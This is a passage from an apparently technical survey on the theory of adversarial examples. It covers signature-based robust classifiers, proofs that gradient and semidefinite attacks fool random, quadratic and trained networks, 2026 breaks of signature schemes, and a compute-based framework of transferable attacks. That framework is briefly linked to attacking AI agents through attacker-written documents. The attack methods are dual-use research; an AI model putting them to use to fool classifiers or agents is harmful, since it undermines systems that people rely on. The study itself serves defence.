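The complete input has 784 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,884 bits. The classifier decodes the key and checks the signature, then outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and the tamper symbol otherwise. Genuine signatures always pass, so the classifier makes the same errors as h on unaltered images.

Suppose an efficient attacker A could beat this classifier with at most 1,000 changes. A forger could then use A to break the signature scheme:

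1. The forger receives a verification key without its signing key.
2. It draws an image x with label y, and asks for a signature σ on x.
3. It encodes the key and gives A the complete input and the label.
4. A returns an altered input. The forger outputs the image x′ and the signature σ′ from it.

A sees exactly what it would see in the attack game. If it wins, the classifier has accepted σ′, and because A made at most 1,000 changes, the classifier checked σ′ against the original key. If x′ differs from x, then σ′ is a forgery. If x′ equals x, then h was already wrong about x, which happens with probability α. So

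P(A wins) ≤ α + P(forgery),

and the probability of a forgery is negligible. In the example, the computational risk is at most 2%.

The budget of 1,000 exceeds the number of pixels, so the attacker could replace the whole image and still fail. White-box access doesn't help, because the classifier contains no secrets. The proof requires that the forger can efficiently run h and generate images. If it can't, the signature scheme has to be secure even against attackers who can query those processes.

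An unbounded adversary searches the images within 20 flips of x and finds a misclassified one for 90% of inputs. It then tries all 2¹⁰⁰ possible signatures until it finds one that is valid for the altered image, which must exist because the signing key can be used to sign any image. The adversary changes at most 20 bits of the image and 100 bits of the signature, for a total of 120, and leaves the verification key unchanged. In general, it needs at most b + ℓ changes, where ℓ is the length of the signature.

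These numbers only illustrate the theorem, which is about growing input lengths. For a fixed input length, a designer has to choose a concrete limit on the attacker's computation, such as 2⁸⁰ steps, and a scheme that withstands attacks within that limit.

### How much the length of the signature matters

Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the key length. As the length n of the encoded key increases, an unbounded adversary therefore needs very few changes to fool the classifier, while an efficient attacker fails with any budget up to a fixed fraction of n. Signatures this short require one-way functions that are exponentially hard to invert, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. This hardness lets the designer use a much smaller key and hash the image to a short string before signing it.

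Plain one-way functions still give a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers. With Lamport's scheme and 128-bit strings, a signature on 784 pixels has about 100,000 bits and the verification key has about 200,000. If the code stretched the key to 10 million bits and tolerated changes to 10% of them, efficient attackers would fail even with a million changes. An unbounded adversary who flips 20 pixels only has to replace the 20 strings that sign them, for a total of at most 20 + 20 × 128 = 2,580 changes. Both numbers grow in proportion to the length of the strings, whereas with short signatures the unbounded adversary's number grows much more slowly. The stronger assumption therefore reduces the number of changes an unbounded adversary needs, but it isn't needed for protection against efficient attackers.

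### Always giving a label

A classifier that reads traffic signs in real time must label even suspicious-looking inputs. Garg and colleagues therefore describe another task, in which the classifier never outputs the tamper symbol. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and n copies of a string as long as a signature. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. Both labels are equally common. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies passes signature verification.

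The attacker can't change the decoded message or key without exceeding the code's tolerance. To turn a 1 into a 0, it must therefore spoil every copy of the signature, which takes at least n changes, more than the tolerance allows. With a single copy, a few changes would be enough. To turn a 0 into a 1, it must forge a valid signature on the message without having seen one. The computational risk is therefore negligible. An unbounded adversary can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one of the copies. It wins on every input with label 0, so the adversarial risk is at least 1/2.

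With n = 10,000, 100-bit signatures and the same 10% tolerance, an input has 1,020,000 bits. An unbounded adversary can change the classifier's output from 0 to 1 by flipping at most 100 bits. With 1,000 flips, an efficient attacker fails to change the output in either direction, and even an unbounded adversary can't change it from 1 to 0.

Because the label now describes the signature, this version can't protect an existing image classifier. A follow-up, *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022), also avoids the tamper symbol. Its inputs contain the label and a signature on it, which the classifier recovers by list decoding, a method that returns a short list of possible messages. Only an unbounded attacker can add a validly signed wrong label to the list, so against an efficient attacker the classifier outputs the one label with a valid signature. This task is also artificial,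 because the input contains its own label.

Detection would offer much less if computing time were unlimited. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a proof by Tramèr that, if computation is disregarded, detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them robustly. With unlimited time, a classifier with a reliable detector could search near a suspicious input for one that the detector accepts, then output that input's label. On signed images, this search would also find forged signatures, because the detector is reliable only against efficient attackers.

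### Wrapping a task that is hard to learn

The signed-image result concerns one classifier, h. A different classifier for the same images might resist even an unbounded adversary, as human vision presumably does. Garg and colleagues therefore also apply their construction to tasks for which no efficient learner can find a robust classifier.

One example is a task from Degwekar and colleagues in which the first bit of the input is a copy of the label. An attacker who erases that bit reduces every efficient learner to guessing. With a signature and an encoded key attached, an efficient attacker can no longer erase the bit unnoticed, so a classifier that verifies the signature and then reads the first bit has a computational risk close to 0.

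An unbounded adversary can erase the bit and forge a new signature, so it can fool any classifier that an efficient learner can produce. If an efficient learner could produce a classifier that resists this adversary on the signed task, it could also solve the original task by generating keys and signing the original examples itself.

Garg and colleagues put the adversarial risk of these learned classifiers at almost 100%. That is too high for a task with two equally common labels, because a classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time whatever the attacker does. The correct figure is about 50%, which is still far above the computational risk of close to 0.

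### A gap implies hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose the following conditions hold:

1. An efficient learner produces classifiers with a computational risk of at most α.
2. With the same budget, their adversarial risk is at least β.
3. The difference β − α is at least one over a polynomial in n.
4. An efficient program can generate labelled examples.
5. An efficient program can check whether two inputs are within the budget of each other.

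Then an efficient program can generate random logical formulas that are almost always satisfiable, but no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a satisfying assignment for them.

The program first runs the challenger's steps in the attack game, training a classifier h and drawing an input x with label y. It then translates the statement "some x′ within distance b of x has h(x′) ≠ y" into a formula, using the standard method for proving that satisfiability is NP-complete. Any satisfying assignment contains such an x′. The formula is therefore satisfiable with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm finds a satisfying assignment with probability at most α plus a negligible amount.

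If α is 2% and β is 90%, up to one formula in ten has no solution, and an efficient solver may succeed on one in 50. To remove both exceptions, the program first combines 100 of these formulas into a larger one, which is solved by solving at least 46 of them, halfway between 2 and 90. On average at least 90 are satisfiable, so the larger formula almost always has a solution. An efficient solver solves at most about two on average, so it can solve 46 or more at most 2/46 of the time, or about 4%.

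The program then combines many such formulas and requires solutions to all of them. If the solver's successes were independent, its chance of solving 50 formulas would be about 10⁻⁶⁸. A solver could work on them jointly, but a known theorem about repeated puzzles shows that its chance still becomes negligible as the number of formulas grows.

An efficient program can check the Hamming distance, the usual ℓₚ distances and their restricted versions. The theorem doesn't apply to a budget such as "any change that a person wouldn't notice" unless an efficient program can check that too.

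The proof also needs a condition that Garg and colleagues don't list. The computational risk must hold against attackers with white-box access, because the formula contains a description of h. Otherwise, a learner could hide a random secret string in its classifier and make the classifier err on any input that contains the string. A black-box attacker would need exponentially many queries to find the string, so there would be a large gap, but a solver could read it from the formula. If the classifier is fixed in advance, the condition holds automatically, because an attacker's circuit can have the classifier's description built in.

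If the attacker has white-box access, an unconditional proof of a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers would also prove that P ≠ NP. Until someone proves that, every such result must rest on an assumption. This includes the weaker guarantees that Garg and colleagues propose for existing defences. Those guarantees would rule out only efficient attackers, so they might cover larger perturbation budgets than current certificates do.

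The construction starts from one-way functions, but the converse yields only formulas that are hard to solve. To get a one-way function, the program would have to generate each formula together with a solution, but it draws x and h without knowing any adversarial example. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness implies that one-way functions exist.

### What a signature can protect

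Natural images don't come with signatures, and Marro and Lombardi describe the result as an average-case one that depends on requiring a valid signature with each input. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that critics may call their task ad hoc, but they argue that natural tasks might also have a large gap, because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length. That number is weak evidence, because a linear classifier has just as many possible alterations and an attacker can find the best one from the weights. On the small image networks that Marro and Lombardi tested, fast attacks came within about 5% of the true minimum distance on average.

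The signature protects h but does not make it any better at recognising images, and it also causes the classifier to reject inputs with harmless changes. If noise flips each bit of the image and signature with a probability of 0.1%, all 884 bits stay unchanged only 41% of the time, so the classifier fails to label 59% of inputs that no attacker has altered.

Fresh keys cause a further problem outside the game. Anyone can generate a key pair, so an attacker can compose a misleading image from scratch and sign it, and the classifier will accept the signature. The challenger in the game would reject such an image because it is too far from the original, but a classifier in use has no challenger to check this. It would need a list of trusted verification keys, as in the simplest version of the construction. Needing this list is less of a problem in practice than in the theory of learning, because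 a company can ship the keys with its software.

Signed media come close to this arrangement. According to Eddan Katz in *AI Frontiers*, new laws in the EU and California require AI companies, and eventually camera makers, to sign the media they produce. A classifier that accepted only photographs with a trusted camera's signature would be safe from efficient attackers who alter the files after signing. It would have to reject every unsigned photograph, because otherwise an attacker could remove the signature.

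Even then, the signature protects a photograph only from changes made after the camera signs it. If someone puts an adversarial sticker on a road sign, the camera will sign a photograph of the altered road sign. An attacker may also be able to submit a different photograph with a genuine signature, because the same key signs many photographs.

### One-way functions and broken schemes in 2026

The assumption that one-way functions exist is much weaker than the assumption that a particular signature scheme is secure. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that an AI model had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. The attack reduces finding the secret key to finding shortest vectors in lattices of about half the original dimension (Straznickas and Weis, 2026). For the smallest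 version of HAWK, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). The attack still takes exponential time. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's original security, but HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the design was less secure than hoped but the underlying mathematics had not failed. A classifier that relied on HAWK with keys of a fixed size would have lost much of its protection, although a theorem about polynomial-time attackers would still apply.

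On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the new US post-quantum standards, and withheld their methods. A day earlier, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) had concluded from the evidence then available that the mathematical foundations of cryptography were not crumbling. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

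*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) why these assumptions are especially exposed. Public-key encryption needs a function that is hard to reverse without a secret shortcut, and people have found only a handful of mathematical structures that provide such a function. Designers of symmetric ciphers, where both sides share a key, can use deliberately messy functions instead.

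One-way functions don't need a secret shortcut either, and they are enough to build signatures. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, the official list that records HAWK's withdrawal, still includes FAEST, a scheme built from symmetric cryptography. Garg and colleagues' construction could therefore remain secure even if all public-key encryption were broken. Its basic assumption would be false only if every easily computed function were also easy to invert on random outputs.

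Replacing a broken signature scheme would probably make the inputs longer. Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, calls large sizes the main issue with the current post-quantum signature algorithms. Longer signatures take more space but don't make forgery easier for an efficient attacker.

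## 2019 to 2026: classifiers on which a fast attack is proved to work

Garg and colleagues' signed classifiers resist efficient attackers, but researchers have proved that a polynomial-time attack works on some classifiers without such protection. Linear classifiers are the simplest case. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers proved similar results for quadratic classifiers, neural networks with random weights and, in limited settings, trained networks.

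### Finding an example or ruling one out

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial f(x). If f has degree 1, the classifier is linear. Degree 2 adds products such as x₁x₂, so the best change to one coordinate depends on the changes to the others.

Suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to δ. To make f(x + z) negative, the attacker tries to maximise −f(x + z) over the box of permitted changes z. When f has degree 2, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues require an algorithm to find a value at least as high as the maximum over the box, but let it change each coordinate by up to γδ, where γ is at least 1. Most approximation algorithms would instead stay inside the box and return a lower value.

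If the resulting value is positive, the algorithm has found an adversarial example within γδ. If it isn't, the maximum over the box isn't positive either, so no adversarial example lies within δ. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 4, for example, the algorithm must find an adversarial example if one lies within 0.1, and must prove that none lies within 0.1 if the nearest is more than 0.4 away. If the nearest is 0.2 away, it may do either.

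### From numbers to vectors and back

For degree 2, the algorithm replaces each change zᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most δ, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the inner product uᵢ·uⱼ. An extra vector of length 1 stands for the number 1, so a term with only one zᵢ uses the inner product of uᵢ and this extra vector. Finding the best vectors is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time to any desired precision. Vectors that all lie along one line behave like ordinary numbers, so the best value over vectors is at least as high as the best value over numbers.

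Take δ = 1 and suppose that, near some input x,

f(x + z) = 1.2 + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃.

If each zᵢ is between −1 and 1, the three products add up to at least −1, with the minimum at (1, 1, −1). The score therefore never falls below 0.2, and no adversarial example exists within the budget. But three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120° to each other have inner products of −½, which add up to −1.5 and lower the score to −0.3. The algorithm therefore can't certify x as safe.

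It then turns the vectors back into numbers by drawing a random Gaussian vector and taking its inner product with each uᵢ. If uᵢ has a part along the extra vector, the algorithm keeps that part unchanged. One possible result is z = (1.4, −0.4, −1), for which the products add up to −1.56 and the score is −0.36. This is an adversarial example, although one coordinate exceeds the budget by 40%. If the constant in f had been 1.6 instead of 1.2, the lowest score over vectors would have been 0.1, and the algorithm would have certified x.

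The rounding works because the average of zᵢzⱼ over many draws equals uᵢ·uⱼ. The average value of a rounded solution therefore equals the value of the semidefinite program. A single draw reaches at least that value with constant probability, so a few draws are enough. Each rounded coordinate has typical size δ or less, but the largest of n coordinates grows with n, which makes γ on the order of √(log n). With 784 pixels, every coordinate stays within 4δ on about 95% of draws. Freezing a coordinate removes a variable, so the same method works on the free coordinates, and γ depends on how many of them there are.

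An algorithm with a much smaller γ would be surprising, because it would also beat the best known polynomial-time algorithm for quadratic programming. That problem is to choose n values of +1 or −1 to maximise a weighted sum of their pairwise products. The attack algorithm would approximate it to within a factor of about γ², and the best known factor is on the order of log n, which corresponds to γ = √(log n). The proven limit is smaller. Earlier work had shown that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of (log n)ᶜ, assuming that algorithms only slightly slower than polynomial can't solve all NP problems.

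### Using the attack to train

Awasthi and colleagues also turn the attack into a training method. The learner proposes a polynomial and attacks it at every training example. Each successful attack gives a linear constraint that later proposals must satisfy. If some quadratic classifier resists all changes up to δ, the learner takes polynomial time to find one that resists changes up to δ/γ on nearly all inputs.

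Quadratic programming limits this method too. Awasthi and colleagues construct on the order of n² labelled points that almost completely determine any quadratic polynomial that classifies them correctly. A robust classifier for these points exists only if a given quadratic program has a small maximum. The construction needs more than one point because a single point can be classified robustly by giving every input the same label. If NP ≠ RP (RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve), every efficient learner of this kind has to give up some robustness. An efficient learner that must achieve the full δ can't even guarantee a quadratic classifier with an error rate below 25% under attack, although a perfect one exists.

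### Two-layer networks

A ReLU can be written as max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, and |t| is the largest value of y·t for y between −1 and 1. In a network with one layer of ReLUs, the attacker can therefore treat y as an extra variable for each unit whose output helps the attack. This gives products of y's and z's, much as in the quadratic case. The units that hurt the attack contribute −|t|, which a convex program can handle directly.

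A negative value of the semidefinite program still proves that x is safe. But Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee that rounding will find an adversarial example in a network depends on properties of the program's solution. They tested the attack on MNIST digits, using a network with 1,024 hidden units that they had trained to resist projected gradient descent. They ran their attack and projected gradient descent with the same ℓ∞ budgets.

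| Budget | Images on which gradient descent succeeded | Images on which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | new attack succeeded on 297 of 300 | new attack succeeded on 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | 138 of 138 | 45 of 100 |

The 800 images were chosen at random, but the last 100 were the ones on which the network's two highest outputs were closest together, so the 45% figure isn't typical. The attack also aimed at only one wrong label per image, which probably lowered its success rate. Gradient descent alone would have given a considerable overestimate of this network's robustness. Finding the extra examples was slow, taking about 200 seconds per image on a desktop computer.

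### One step on a random network

Gradient attacks on ordinary networks often succeed within a few steps. Concentration of measure doesn't explain why, because it shows only that errors are close by, and the attacks it led to on product distributions need huge numbers of samples. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks are easy to attack because they behave almost like linear functions. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for networks with random weights, such as networks that haven't been trained yet.

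Their network takes d inputs of typical size 1, so the input x has length √d. It has k hidden units, each with a random weight vector of length about 1. The output f(x) is the sum of the units' values, taken with random signs and divided by √k. The k terms largely cancel, leaving a sum of about √k, so f(x) is about 1. The gradient is a similar sum of k vectors, so its length is also about 1.

A step of length s against the gradient changes the output by about s times the gradient's length. A step of length about 1 therefore brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. This step is about 1/√d of the input's length. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values and √d is about 388, so the step is about 0.26% of the input's length and changes each value by roughly 0.0026 on average.

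The output of a wide ReLU network with random weights is approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.71, and its gradient has a length of about 0.71. The step needed to flip the output's sign is the output's absolute value divided by the gradient's length, which behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. A step of length 1 therefore flips the sign for about 68% of random networks, and a step of length 2 for about 95%.

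This assumes that the gradient barely changes over the attacker's step. Bubeck and colleagues bound the error with a lemma. If an attacker aims to change the output by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within one step's length of the starting point. Suppose the output is 0.8, the gradient has length 0.9 and the attacker aims for −0.4. Then η is −1.2 and the step has length 1.2/0.9 ≈ 1.33. If the gradient changes by at most 20% of its length, the error is at most 0.24, so the output ends at −0.16 or below. If the gradient could change by 50%, the output might end as high as 0.2, and the attack could fail.

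In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. A step of length 1 in a typical direction turns the input by 1/388 of a radian, which switches only about one unit in 1,200. The difficult part of the proof is that the attacker's direction isn't typical, because it depends on the same weights that determine which units switch. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for every direction at once, which is why they need limits on the network's width.

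The same calculation shows that the attacker needs a longer step when some coordinates are frozen. If only 1,000 of the 150,528 values are free, the free part of the gradient has a length of about √(1,000/150,528) ≈ 0.08, so the step has to be about 12 units long, or 3.2% of the input's length. In general, the relative change is about one over the square root of the number of free coordinates.

These theorems hold for a fixed input and a randomly drawn network, so they apply to any distribution of inputs. In the product-distribution results, the classifier is fixed and the input is random. An attack succeeds here if it changes the prediction, since a random network's predictions aren't meant to match any particular label.

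### Wider and deeper networks

The first theorem of this kind came a year earlier. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the output within a distance of about 1, up to a logarithmic factor. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. This narrowing keeps the gradient from vanishing because, even after many units switch off, the remaining ones can still produce every possible output of the next layer. If the slope stays above some constant and the output starts small, an attacker who keeps decreasing the output along the gradient must reach zero.

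Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for narrow layers in two-layer networks. For smooth activation functions, the width can range from a constant to nearly exponential in d. For ReLUs, it must be between about d·log²d and about exp(d^0.24). Both results are asymptotic in d, and if all the unspecified constants in the ReLU theorem were 1, no width would meet its conditions for d = 150,528.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step attack to networks with any fixed number of layers. The widths can vary from layer to layer, provided the narrowest layer isn't exponentially narrower than the widest. Their bound on the step size grows exponentially with the number of layers.

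Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, a random ReLU network with input dimension d and at least d³ layers of suitable width gives almost the same output for every input of the same length. The output's sign never changes, so the network has no adversarial examples. This happens because each layer shrinks the angle between inputs. Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one wide random layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. For d = 1,000, however, d³ is a billion layers, and a network that gives every input the same label is useless as a classifier.

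*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Its proof only needs the network to be nearly linear along the attacker's path, not in every direction. The gradient at x depends on only a small part of the randomness in the first layer's weights, so the rest can be treated as a fresh random draw when the attacker takes its step. This makes the output at the new point easy to calculate. The theorem covers almost all common activation functions.

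Montanari and Wu also describe a case where adversarial examples might exist but be hard to find. If a very deep random network were adjusted so that both labels were common, concentration would put adversarial examples near most inputs. But the output of such a network becomes rougher as depth increases, so a single gradient step would be less likely to find them. Nobody has settled whether the attack works on these adjusted networks.

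### Convolutional networks

Most networks that classify images are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position. A random convolutional network therefore has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected one. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that adversarial examples exist in these networks too, but gave no way to find them.

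The proof is simplest for odd activation functions, for which negating the input negates the output. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the random first-layer weights, so x is statistically no different from any rotated copy. Negating the network's input flips the sign of its output, so half of all rotated copies get each sign. By concentration of measure, almost every copy is therefore close to one with the opposite sign. The later layers can be anything, as long as their activations are odd.

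The guaranteed distance depends on the number of channels, meaning the number of values the input has at each position. With 512 channels, Daniely's bound for a 99% chance of success is 58% of the input's length in the worst case, and much less when the values at different positions are unrelated. The theorem gives no useful bound for a photograph, which has three colour channels per pixel.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) supplied the missing attack. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, the step's length relative to the input's norm is again about one over the square root of the total number of values, which is essentially the smallest possible. Daniely and Mehalel mainly had to bound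 how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. They used a Fourier decomposition to split the layer into small blocks that act separately, then applied standard results about random matrices to each block.

| Result | Networks | Depth | Width | What finds the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | fixed | each layer much narrower than the last | gradient flow |
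| Bubeck and colleagues | fully connected, smooth or ReLU | two layers | less than exponential in d; ReLU networks must also be wider than d | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | fixed | no exponential gap between layers | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, most activations | fixed | must grow with d; no upper limit | one gradient step |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU or odd | fixed for ReLU, any for odd | no upper limit; for ReLU, channels must outgrow the logarithm of the input's size | nothing; existence only |
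| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth | fixed | channels can't increase much from layer to layer, and must number at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions | one gradient step |

The last set of conditions probably excludes many practical image networks, which start with three colour channels and widen quickly. It also excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to cover it.

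### Trained networks are not random

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, object to the random-network results that networks with random weights are not used in practice and that training might remove the weakness. They prove that, in one setting, training produces fragile networks even though robust ones exist.

They consider two-layer ReLU networks that gradient flow has trained until they classify every training example correctly. The training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. A robust network for such data gives each example its own hidden unit, which responds only to that example. For instance, suppose d = 10,000 and there are 3,000 examples, 1,500 with each label, all exactly at right angles to each other. Each input then has length 100, and the robust network withstands any perturbation of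 length up to almost 25.

Gradient flow reaches a different solution because it is biased toward small weights. Sharing hidden units between examples requires smaller weights than giving each example its own unit, so every unit responds to a mixture of many examples. An attacker can exploit this by adding up all the training inputs with label +1, subtracting those with label −1, and scaling the result down. The perturbation contains only about 1/3,000 of each example, but the contributions add up inside the shared units. Up to a constant factor, its length is √(d/m) for m training examples, or about 2 here. Subtracting it from any training input with label +1, or adding it to any with label −1, flips the network's output.

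This attack needs the training data, which Głuch and Urbanke kept secret from their attacker, but it doesn't need queries or the network's weights. The same perturbation works on every training example, and on every network of any width that gradient flow could have reached when training on that data.

The theorem covers only small training sets. For inputs drawn at random from a sphere, it covers roughly √d examples, and the size of the perturbation grows to about d^(1/4), which is 10 for d = 10,000. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger sets in which few examples lie exactly at the margin, where the network's confidence is lowest. In their experiments, the perturbation also flipped almost all labels when the training set was much larger than the input dimension.

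Training can also leave some of the random starting weights unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that never vary in some directions, such as images in which some pixels near the edge are black in every training example. Training adjusts a pixel's weights in proportion to its value, so the weights for these pixels keep their random starting values unless the training method also shrinks all weights. The paper proves that the gradient in these unused directions can be large and grows with the share of directions that are unused. Much as with a random network, an attacker can therefore change the output by altering pixels that carry no information. A defender who knows which pixels these are can set them back to black.

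Daniely and Schacham also tried gradient descent on ordinary networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, a change of a few units was enough to flip the label. The random-network calculation suggests a change of about 1, which is somewhat smaller but on a similar scale.

Training against attacks does help. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Goodfellow and colleagues made networks somewhat resistant to one-step attacks by training them on the inputs such attacks produced. Aleksander Madry and colleagues then found that many-step attacks still fooled these networks, and that training against many-step attacks protected networks better. None of the theorems about random or trained networks covers training against attacks.

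In the 2026 experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks needed less distortion at higher resolution, even on protected networks. These results fit the 1/√d rule but don't establish that near-linearity is the cause.

### Why this doesn't contradict NP-hardness

An attack that works on 95% or even 99.9% of random networks can fail on every network that encodes a logic puzzle, because such networks almost never arise at random. In Wurm's translation of 3-SAT, for example, every variable starts exactly at the point where its units switch on, so the gradient changes completely as soon as the attacker moves. On a wide random network, by contrast, a short step switches very few units.

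The random-network theorems also concern an easier problem. They guarantee that some small change flips the sign, while the NP-complete problem is to decide whether any change within a given budget does. With a budget of 0.1, a gradient step flips the sign for only about 8% of wide random ReLU networks. When it fails, the attacker has no proof that other directions would fail too.

For quadratic classifiers, the extra factor γ makes it possible for the guarantee to hold in the worst case. The exact problem is still NP-hard, but the algorithm doesn't have to solve it, because it guarantees no particular answer when the distance to the nearest adversarial example is between δ and γδ.

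## 2022 to 2026: when attacker and defender have different amounts of computation

Polynomial time is a coarse measure of computing power. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack on independent coordinates, whose bound grows as n¹², and a defender who trains for n² steps both count as efficient. When n = 100, n¹² is 10²⁰ times as large as n². Some theorists have therefore begun to compare the attacker's and defender's computational budgets directly.

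In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (revised in 2026), Greg Głuch, Shafi Goldwasser and Anastasiia Struss give one side circuits of size S and the other circuits of size about √S. They ask when the side with more computation has a single strategy that beats every smaller opponent.

### Natural-looking inputs instead of small changes

Instead of limiting the distance from an original input, this framework lets the attacker submit any inputs that the defender can't distinguish from natural ones. The framework suits attacks on AI agents, which read web pages and documents that an attacker may have written. It doesn't suit a spammer who needs a version of one particular email, because a successful attack may consist of entirely different emails.

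For each input, the defender outputs a label and may also flag the input as suspicious. A transferable attack is a single procedure for producing inputs that works against every defender below a given size. It works if each of these defenders mislabels a large share of the attacker's inputs and flags them about as often as natural ones. The attacker could easily meet the first condition alone by sending strange strings that no small circuit can label correctly, or the second alone by passing on natural inputs.

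An adversarial defence publishes one model f, which must be accurate on natural inputs, and one flagging rule R. It keeps secret only the random choices and training data that R uses. Against every attacker below a given size, either f labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly or R flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. A wrong label counts as an error even if R flags the input, but the definition is looser than Garg and colleagues' game because it doesn't limit how often R may flag natural inputs.

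The absence of a transferable attack doesn't immediately give a defence. It means that every attacker loses to some defender, possibly a different one for each attacker, whereas a defence has to withstand all attackers with the same model and rule.

A simple task shows how a defence can work. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the label is 1 from some unknown threshold upwards. In the training examples, the number 400 has label 0, the number 420 has label 1, and no number between them appears. The defender publishes the rule "1 from 401 upwards" and flags every number from 401 to 419, since the examples allow either label there. All the model's mistakes lie in this range, which contains only 1.9% of natural inputs. So an attacker who causes errors on half of its inputs will have at least half of them flagged, however much computation it uses. *The Good, the Bad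 and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that defences against attackers with unlimited computation exist for all tasks of bounded VC dimension.

Public-key encryption can be used to construct a task with a transferable attack. Anyone can encrypt a bit with the public key, but without the secret key no efficient algorithm can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. Each natural input contains the same bit twice, once in plain form and once encrypted, and its label is the bit that was encrypted. A defender can label natural inputs perfectly by reading the plain bit.

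The attacker instead chooses the two bits independently at random. No efficient defender can tell whether they match, so the inputs look natural, and none can label noticeably more than half of them correctly. Independence matters because if the attacker always made the bits differ, a defender could be right every time by answering with the opposite of the plain bit.

Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss can give any classification task this weakness by appending an encrypted 0 to every natural input and defining the labels so that an encrypted 1 reverses them. The appended bits make every efficient defender vulnerable, whereas Garg and colleagues had appended signatures to inputs to protect a classifier.

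### An attack or a defence for every classification task

The main theorem applies to every classification task that circuits of size about √S can learn. More exactly, the learner's size is √S/(4 log S). At least one of the following then exists:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) against all defenders of size o(√S);
- an adversarial defence of size O(S) against all attackers of size o(√S).

Here O(S) means at most a constant times S, and o(√S) means a size whose ratio to √S approaches zero as the inputs get longer. The side with the winning strategy therefore needs roughly the square of its opponents' computation.

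Suppose the learner has an error rate below 1% at least 99% of the time. In one version of the theorem, the attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of the attack's inputs, while changing the rate at which the defender flags inputs by less than one percentage point. If no such attack exists, there is a defence that, against any small attacker, either errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate that differs from its rate on natural inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points.

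That second guarantee is very weak. If the rule flags about half of all natural inputs, someone would need at least 100 million inputs to notice such a small difference. Even then, they would know only that an attack was under way, and couldn't tell which inputs were part of it.

### Why one attack can beat every defender

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game. In a small version with two attackers and two defenders, each entry of the payoff matrix is the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly.

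| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Attacker 2 | 30% | 90% |

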